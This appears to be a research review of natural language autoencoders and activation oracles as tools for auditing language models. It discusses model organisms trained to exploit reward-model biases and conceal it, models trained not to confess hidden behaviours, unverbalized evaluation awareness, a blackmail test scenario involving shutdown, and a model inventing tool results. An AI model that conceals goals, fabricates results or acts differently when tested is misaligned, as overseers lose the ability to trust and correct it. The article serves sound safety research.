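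Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not include. This is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, so some "false" details may be closer to the truth than the judge's labels suggest. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, so an auditor can't expect further training to fix the problem. The flat rate also suggests that reinforcement learning isn't the direct cause.

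Zhang and Turner got a worse result when they trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B. A judge model rated 21% of its claims as true of the text after the warm start, but only 7.6% after reinforcement learning, while the FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70. The model is small and they used only 20,000 documents, so the low percentages may not carry over to larger NLAs. Still, their NLA reconstructed activations better than the Opus 4.6 NLA, which had an FVE of 0.61, but made far less accurate claims.

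They also tried to train an NLA to produce false descriptions. For its warm start, they told Claude to write descriptions in which every statement was false. After training, this NLA's FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the ordinary NLA's, although only 0.7% of its claims were true.

The false claims may work as a code, varying with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learns. A simpler explanation is that a few true words at the end of each description account for most of the score, so the other paragraphs could contain almost anything. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and an NLA's final paragraph describes that word. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

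Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, every warm-start description ended with the opinion that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, presumably because a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information and uses up part of the 150-token limit. An invented detail that changes with the text may help the reconstructor, so it can remain after training.

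Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. They compared the descriptions at the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. Both rules are sensible ways to decide what to investigate, but they may overlap, because a broad theme is likely to recur more often than a detail. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten activations come from almost the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all, so one error can appear ten times.

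The reconstructor can't be used to settle whether a particular claim in a description is true. When the researchers deleted a true claim, the reconstruction got worse by more than when they deleted a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were too noisy to apply to individual claims.

The check is also easy to fool. Dingeto had an adversary edit descriptions to raise the reconstruction score while keeping a lie in them, and the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for the lie.

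### Enough to find the activation

Anthropic counts an explanation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this tests whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

Their example is a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, and the second says what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation just as well from the first clause alone, deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second clause with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words pushed the reconstructed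 vector away from the real one.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Texas seemed to lead the model to "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this intervention could have exposed the error. A reconstruction score can't expose errors this way, because it doesn't depend on what the model does next.

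The argument is right about the training objective, but Šekrst and Geld overstate it when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to the characterizing part. They acknowledge elsewhere that changing that part can change the reconstruction. When it does, wording that brings the reconstructed vector closer to the real one scores higher, and true claims about the text do this more often than false ones. The score is therefore weak evidence of truth, and how weak it is matters in practice.

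In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen3-8B. The reconstructor turned descriptions of 1,000 activations back into vectors, and the nearest of the 1,000 real activations was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the conversion to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

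The descriptions were often false. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. When the model was about to answer a multiplication problem, the descriptions mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the right answer was. On problems of medium difficulty, a simple classifier could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time, so the activation contained information that the verbalizer didn't report.

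Denamganaï compared identifying an activation with telling true claims from false ones. The reconstructor converted the verbalizer's description and several alternatives into vectors, and each comparison tested which of two vectors was closer to the real activation. When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the vector from the verbalizer's description was closer in all 320 comparisons, eight in each of 40 conversations.

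The other rivals were copies of the original with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright" in one conversation. The original won 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Over 35 conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The test also favored the NLA, because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and could compare its vectors with the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

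The geometry helps explain the low score. The original reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token to make the description false moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error. A step of that size at right angles increases the error to only about 22.06 degrees. Using a description of another conversation increased the error by almost 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, which is more than the false one-token change did.

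The experiment assumes, as Denamganaï states, that the verbalizer's original description is true, which is doubtful. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim leaves no difference in truth for the reconstructor to detect. A reconstructor that always chose a true claim over a false one, and chose at random when both were false, would score 60% if a fifth of the original claims were true. A share that low is plausible, given the 7.6% that Zhang and Turner measured on an NLA for a model of the same family. The low score could therefore come from a reconstructor that can't distinguish true claims from false ones, from descriptions that contain few true claims, or from both.

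Denamganaï also tested only one released NLA, with one random seed and one activation per conversation, and the changed claims were all about the conversation's content. The difference between 320 out of 320 and 60.2% is too large to be due to chance, but this test doesn't establish 60.2% as the accuracy of NLAs in general.

### Editing the description and steering the model

The steering experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are better evidence that descriptions contain true information about the model. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description altered the rhyme about half the time, and changing "reward" to "penalty" led to more odd numbers.

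A stricter version of the rhyme test failed on Opus 4.6. The researchers replaced the model's activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding the difference between two reconstructions to the activation, and the rhyme did not change. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, for which they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The failure may be due to the choice of layer, but it could also mean that the description left out something the model needed.

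Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering vector carries the content of the edit. A model steered toward "penalty" may respond as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers incur a penalty. Similarly, telling someone that the bakery has closed may send them home, but it doesn't show that they were going there for bread. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice of number, but not whether it encodes a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions, or a leaning toward even numbers.

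They nevertheless propose using the method as a routine check. An auditor would edit the clause that says what the activation does and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction didn't change, the auditor would mark the clause as unverified. If it did, the auditor would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changed as the clause predicts. The auditor would also report clauses that identify the activation separately from those that characterize it, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports.

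The check takes little extra work because the reconstructor already exists, and it would detect clauses that have no effect. But it doesn't fully answer their own objection, because the vector would still carry the content of the edit. A useful control would be to add the same vector where the original description made no such claim. If the behavior changed just as much there, the steering would be poor evidence for the description.

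### Training longer, or rewarding accuracy

Better reconstruction does not always make descriptions more informative, so developers cannot rely on training NLAs for longer. Besides the declines on math problems and old books, Bazzani and Mossing found mixed results when they averaged scores over 12 training runs across four versions of the method. Between steps 100 and 500, the NLAs kept improving at revealing a secret word and at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. They did not get better at revealing a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

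The flat scores may only mean that the activations contain little information about a blogger's age. The declines are more worrying because the NLAs' earlier descriptions included information that later ones left out. A developer who saves only the version with the best FVE could discard a more useful one. Testing saved versions on questions like those in the planned audit would be a safer way to choose among them.

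The brief reward for accuracy that made checkable claims more reliable also had side effects. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 read the passage and four continuations sampled from a language model, then score each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. They added

0.0213 × (score − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward, so a perfect 9 added 0.0213 and a 1 subtracted the same amount. After this training, the NLA was less likely to report an injected concept, and its descriptions were slightly vaguer.

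The descriptions became vague when the researchers used the judge throughout training. In one example, the passage described an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge throughout mentioned a "likely university setting", which is correct but gives an auditor very little information.

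Šekrst and Geld also propose using the error rate on checkable claims as a lower limit on the error rate for claims about the model's processing. This kind of training makes that limit less informative. Because the judge skipped claims about the model's inner state, the training lowers the error rate on checkable claims without necessarily changing the error rate on claims about processing.

Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims didn't work either. When Dingeto tried it, the reward rose because the verbalizer merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed the units the measure counted. A separate audit of individual claims found no improvement.

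Dingeto had more success by changing the audited model. The method, RECAP, adds small predictors to that model during training and rewards it for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the toy setting, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, new verbalizers stated 44% to 46% of the facts correctly, compared with almost none without RECAP. But the developer has to decide which facts will matter before training the model, so the method doesn't help an outside auditor who receives a finished model.

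## Do these tools tell an auditor more than the transcript does?

A description of an activation can be true and still only repeat what the auditor can read in the transcript. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, use the term "text inversion" for cases where the explainer recovers the words around the activation and bases its answer on them. When an oracle answers that a model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected doubt in the activation, or it may have recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic" and guessed the rest.

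Oracles get a lot of training in reproducing the input, because about 600,000 of their million training examples consist of predicting nearby text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs sometimes quote the input too, though a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a much longer text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer 12 consecutive activations instead of one, its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, up from 2.8. Training can reward such copying, since a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64.

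### Answering from recovered text

Li and colleagues tested two older ways of putting activations into words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model with no special training, and the model then continues the text. LIT, Pan and colleagues' question-answering method, is the forerunner of activation oracles. The test questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and earlier papers had used them to show that such methods work.

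With Llama-3.1-8B as both the audited model and the explainer, LIT got 64% of the answers right. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the input text and the question but no activations also got 64%. With Ministral-8B, LIT got 61% and the text-only copy got 68%. Patchscopes did much worse than either.

Li and colleagues then did text inversion on purpose, training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text. They gave it the activations from one layer of Llama and passed the recovered text to a language model that received no activations.

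| Fact asked for | LIT, from activations | Language model, from recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79% | 82% |
| Food's country | 45% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 66% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 84% | 76% |
| Product's company | 67% | 68% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 42% |

Both columns average about 64%, so a good score on these questions is no evidence that LIT does more than recover the text, though the similar averages don't prove that it works this way.

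A fairer test needs facts that the audited model has learned and the explainer hasn't. Li and colleagues trained Llama on biographies of invented people and asked LIT about them. When the invented facts matched what a person's name would suggest, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right only 3% of the time, and its answers fit the original facts better than the shuffled ones Llama had learned. When the names and facts were fantasy, neither method answered any question correctly.

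They also reversed the setup, teaching the fantasy facts to the explainer but not to the audited model. LIT got between 12% and 45% of the answers right, although the activations couldn't have contained them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were lucky guesses, but the explainer was evidently also using its own knowledge.

The zeros are less conclusive than they look, because a model can learn someone's favorite food without retrieving it at the layers the explainer reads, which were the first 15 in this study. The study also used fairly small models and didn't cover activation oracles or NLAs.

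### The same words in different circumstances

Another way to rule out text inversion is to keep the words fixed and change what came before them. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of math problems. In each pair, one version gave all the necessary information, such as a swimming pool's length and width, and the other left some out. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's answers to both versions. The activations at these phrases can reflect whether the model has enough information to solve the problem, which a reader couldn't tell from the phrases alone.

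The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and never correctly identified what the incomplete problems lacked.

The researchers also asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed those that a language model could infer from the preceding text. They then edited earlier steps to change the model's reason for switching, while keeping the words at the point being read the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before that point. In one case, the model had been checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer switched to digits, but the phrase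 "units digit" was right next to the words being read.

An oracle's own knowledge is also a problem here. Qwen3 models have learned about events that the Chinese government censors, but often refuse to discuss them. An oracle can describe what such a model withholds, but it started as a copy of Qwen3, which had already learned the same facts. An ordinary Qwen3 given only the conversation did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. Its training had apparently weakened its own censorship.

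Oracles reveal some things that the text doesn't show. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations, the oracle detected a change before a language model reading the output could. But an artificially added vector may be easier to detect than a model's ordinary uncertainty. Better training data helps somewhat. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses training questions chosen so that they can't be answered by recovering the text alone, and reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and false claims.

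### Secret words that appear nowhere in the text

The best evidence that text inversion isn't the full explanation comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden trait. *Activation Oracles* used models trained to play Taboo, a word game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The transcript doesn't contain the word, so an explainer that names it must have found it elsewhere.

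In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained 12 such models from four open models, each with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as its secret word. They used NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained on the original models, so the verbalizers had not been trained on the altered copies. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions.

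Even this could be a guess if the prompts suggested the word, so the researchers compared positions where the three copies of a model were reading identical text. The NLA named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of these positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither the text nor the verbalizer alone can explain this difference, because both were the same for all three copies.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and had the NLA describe the difference. They recovered most of the secret words using only neutral prompts, often from positions before the user's message began. The NLAs also mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for models with other secrets, so recovering those two words is weaker evidence.

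Broader traits were harder to identify. The same team examined three models that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An agent used each tool's output to describe what the training had changed, and graders scored its description from 1 to 5. NLAs averaged 2.67, activation oracles 3.18, and a method that needs no training 3.55. An agent that could only ask the models questions, using at most five prompts, averaged 1.80. The NLAs' output mentioned the relevant subjects but usually opened with remarks about genre and format, which the agent took for the main finding.

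### Knowledge a model can't put into words

Whereas secret words are artificial, Bazzani and Mossing looked for ordinary knowledge that a model has but can't report. After removing documents that gave the answer away, they gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document itself.

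So the descriptions contained something that this reader couldn't get from the transcript, but a better reader could. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the documents alone than Qwen3-8B was with the NLA's help. An auditor with access to a stronger model than the one being audited might do better to have the stronger model read the transcript. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use, but Bazzani and Mossing's test can't show how much an NLA would help them, because Opus 4.8 can already report these traits.

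The researchers got weaker results when they tested whether the NLA's descriptions reveal what caused an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong answer in the last. They collected 438 cases in which the square had caused a wrong answer and 438 in which Qwen gave the same wrong answer without it. A judge tried to tell the two groups apart using the NLA's description of the activation at the last square.

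None of their improvements to the method raised the score much. In an earlier version of the test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked only whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. The new version instead concerns what the model would have done in other circumstances.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, an auditor investigates a model organism without knowing its hidden trait. Researchers compare how well the same auditors do with and without a tool, and the improvement is the tool's uplift.

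Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, the auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

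Agents with an NLA could win without access to the training data. Typically an agent asked for a recipe, got chocolate in it, and then read in the NLA's descriptions that the habit was a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few labeled features from a long list, did not reliably help in any setup. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

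NLAs also improved the results of agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the first part, which contained the invented documents, they found those documents almost immediately and the NLA did not improve their results. NLAs helped explain the individual quirks that agents had already found, but did not help agents find significantly more of them.

This result is useful, but the NLA may not have drawn the story about reward models from that particular activation. It started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the story. This hardly matters for finding the root cause, because the audited model's weights contained the story too, but it does matter if an auditor wants to know what the model's activations represented at a given moment. The researchers also used earlier work on the same model organism to choose the layer. NLAs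 trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick.

Measuring how often a tool helps requires more than one model organism. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, each by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

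With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts, ran them all on the audited model, and returned the replies, without using the activations. The agent's success rate was 58.0% with a version that had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, 53.2% with one that had it write the user's next message, and 51.6% with one that supplied the opening words of its reply.

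Activation oracles were among the best tools that use a model's internals, and beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviors. The gains from internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents and then trained not to confess with the weaker method, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the hardest models, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent perform worse.

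Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent might rarely use the tool, fail to separate the useful output from the noise, or fail to turn the evidence into the right guess. So a tool's accuracy in isolation is a poor guide to how much it helps an agent. Agents can also succeed for the wrong reasons. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that apparently reproduced a published finding from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guarded against this by choosing an auditor model that didn't know about the paper describing their model organism.

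### Predicting what an edit will change

All these games involve traits that someone planted in the model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of tools on behavior that models show without special training. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

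The CHIVE system runs a model on many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigator model picks out surprising behavior and edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it wrongly said the function returns numbers up to "max". When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had misled the model.

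The researchers turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and drop everything in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying. After filtering out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't repeat, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

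A second language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, with up to 32 positions per call for the last two. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The scores below are for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

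| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini much worse at predicting. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either. The researchers varied the number of calls and positions, put the filtered claims back in, and had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings overnight, but none of these changes produced an improvement.

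The predictors did take the tools into account. In one case, Gemma had misexplained a fragment of decompiled code, and the NLA's descriptions correctly suggested that it had memorized the explanation and would repeat it even without the surrounding code. In another, Gemma filled in a streaming channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc", which it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned toward the right answer.

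With the NLA, the predictor became more inclined to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's descriptions, which nearly always mentioned both the thing being edited and the behavior. But the predictor read a description stating outright that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions at every position in the transcript would have raised this only to 1.2%.

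Weaker hints were common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. They contain some information, but that information was already in the transcript. Adding the hints to the transcript-only prediction raised the score by just 0.001.

### Why implanted secrets are easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues argue that narrow training leaves a concept active where it doesn't belong. If descriptions of a model's activations keep mentioning the moon while the model answers an unrelated question, an auditor only has to notice that the word is out of place. The cause of a natural behavior, by contrast, is usually in the prompt. The descriptions may mention that cause, but they also mention everything else in the prompt, so the auditor still has to work out which part mattered.

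This fits the evidence well. NLAs named secret words and the reward-model story, neither of which was in the transcript, but did poorly at revealing whether a black square had changed an answer. AuditBench found that even for implanted behaviors, how much the tools help depends heavily on how researchers implanted them. Success on a model organism is therefore weak evidence about a deployed model, unless the deployed model's problem also leaves a concept where it doesn't belong.

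For some problems, these tools may tell an auditor more than the transcript does. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some of the NLA's descriptions included phrases such as "mock license records", although nobody had trained Qwen to lie about licenses. Only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts suggested fabrication. But the results varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers don't report how well a reader would have detected the fabrication from the transcript alone, which might well reveal that the tool was broken.

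Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that CHIVE has limits too. An auditor doesn't need an NLA to predict the result of an edit they could make themselves, and a complete investigation costs only one or two dollars. The test is a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle. It includes only behaviors whose causes show up clearly when someone changes the prompt, which favors a predictor that reads the prompt. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the experiment. All three tools read activations, so the study can't show whether the missing causal information is absent from activations or is present but these tools can't recover it.

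A further experiment leaves this question open. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and also trained each to predict the other's behavior from the same data the other had learned from. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own, so direct access to its own activations gave a model no measurable advantage, although more training might have produced one.

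Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easy version a bad sign for the hard one. That seems right for questions about which part of a prompt caused a response. It is less clear when the cause is in the training data, as with the English message that got a Russian reply, because editing the prompt can't reveal faulty training examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting explanations that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues checked how much help an auditor needs to come up with such explanations. They described the behavior in four of the NLA paper's case studies to two older Claude models, both trained before the paper appeared, and asked for five possible causes for each. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the case involving a Russian reply, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the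 faulty training data first in nine out of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in three.

The people who wrote those descriptions knew the answers and may have stressed the relevant details without meaning to. Still, the exercise suggests that an engineer could have thought of mismatched languages without the NLA. The case for the tools is stronger when nobody has yet noticed any behavior to explain, for example when an auditor scans a large collection of transcripts for places where the tools' descriptions don't match the text.

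## Can they be trusted on claims nobody can check?

If an activation oracle or an NLA reports that a model suspects it is being tested, nothing in the transcript can confirm the report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written before either tool existed, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the general problem of how developers could train a network to report what it knows when people can't check the answers.

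### The reporter and the diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A network called the predictor takes camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plan if the diamond still appears on its pedestal. But some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must take the swap or the tampering into account, so the information people need is somewhere in its calculations.

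Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable training answers only for plans they understand, so the developers would have to hope that the reporter also answers correctly about plans nobody understands.

Two kinds of reporter would have the same training loss because both answer correctly about simple plans. A direct translator puts the predictor's own picture of the vault into words, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault when the footage wrongly shows it there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the training answers favor the simulator. If misleading footage causes people to mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples, a perfect simulator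 matches all 1,000 labels, but a perfect translator matches only 990.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method with a plausible failure. They consider the simulator a plausible result of training but don't predict it. One possible fix is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is there or not. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a reporter could earn that reward by randomizing its answers. The post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that the human simulator is only one of many reporters that could fit the training data without translating anything.

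### The same problem in oracles and NLAs

An activation oracle is trained on answers that describe the text, so training could produce a counterpart to the human simulator. This oracle would recover the text from the activations and answer as a careful reader would. If asked whether the model suspects it is being tested, it would judge whether the prompt looks like a test. The secret-word experiments show that oracles can report things that aren't in the text, but they don't show that oracles do this when asked about the model's beliefs.

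NLAs have no answer key, so reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward them for agreeing with people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA may therefore report honestly on a model that would lie if asked. They also speculate that a verbalizer given only a single activation is less able to add inferences than a model that can reread the whole conversation.

The warm start weakens both arguments. Training the verbalizer to imitate guesses that Opus 4.5 made from the text is close to training a human simulator, with Claude in place of the human. Reinforcement learning might not correct those guesses, because the explanations "this looks like a benchmark question" and "the model suspects a benchmark" might reconstruct an activation equally well.

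### Three kinds of truth

Denamganaï sorts claims by what makes them true. The examples here come from a test in which a model has the chance to blackmail an engineer named Kyle.

| What the claim is about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The emails mention an engineer named Kyle | The transcript |
| The hidden state | This activation contains information that the emails are fictional | The activation |
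| The model's processing | The model refused because it suspected a test | The whole computation |

In Denamganaï's definition, an activation settles a claim only if the claim is true of every computation that could have produced that activation. Two computations can produce the same activation at one layer and position but differ elsewhere, for instance in whether later steps use the information. So the activation alone can't settle the third claim in the table.

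Researchers know the correct answers only for claims about the input. Denamganaï's 60.2% result concerns such claims, so NLAs could do better or worse on the other two kinds. To label claims about hidden states as true or false, researchers have to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or assume it away.

Some experiments get around this by checking descriptions against facts that someone recorded separately. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, used essays by people with nine native languages. But those records give the writers' native languages, which may differ from the ones Qwen inferred. If Qwen misidentified a native Korean speaker as a native Japanese speaker, a description that correctly reported this mistake would count as wrong.

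### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Developers usually check for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, by looking for remarks about testing in its written reasoning. Fewer remarks could mean less awareness or only less talk about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

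Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that asking the model afterwards may lead it to notice clues it had not put together earlier, and that it might not answer honestly. They used NLAs instead. In the blackmail test, the model learns that Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

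To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of each response and had a language model judge whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model's labels matched theirs 97% of the time.

With CHIVE's prompt edits, researchers could run the experiment to see which predictions were right. But nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect that belief and checked whether the measurement changed as expected.

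The researchers first compared 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with real use. The NLA measurement flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor and found rates above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those 10, no response mentioned a test. But with only two positives in 50, the 95% interval for the floor runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 8% would not be clearly above it.

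They then steered the model with a vector computed from the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a matched prompt that didn't. Steering toward awareness raised the measurement on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The measurement fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

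These results support comparisons between tests or conditions, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurement. The rate depends partly on how many tokens the researchers sample, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware.

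The blackmail test is the only one of the 16 where the model wrote about testing in more than 5% of responses, so the NLA measurement can be checked against what the model wrote. The measurement was lower than the rate of written remarks, perhaps partly because of sampling. If a remark takes up 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the written remarks, so sampling more tokens might not fix the problem.

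### Suspicion or recognition of a format?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they object to calling it a belief about being in a test. A state that represents artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same manipulations in the same way as such a belief would.

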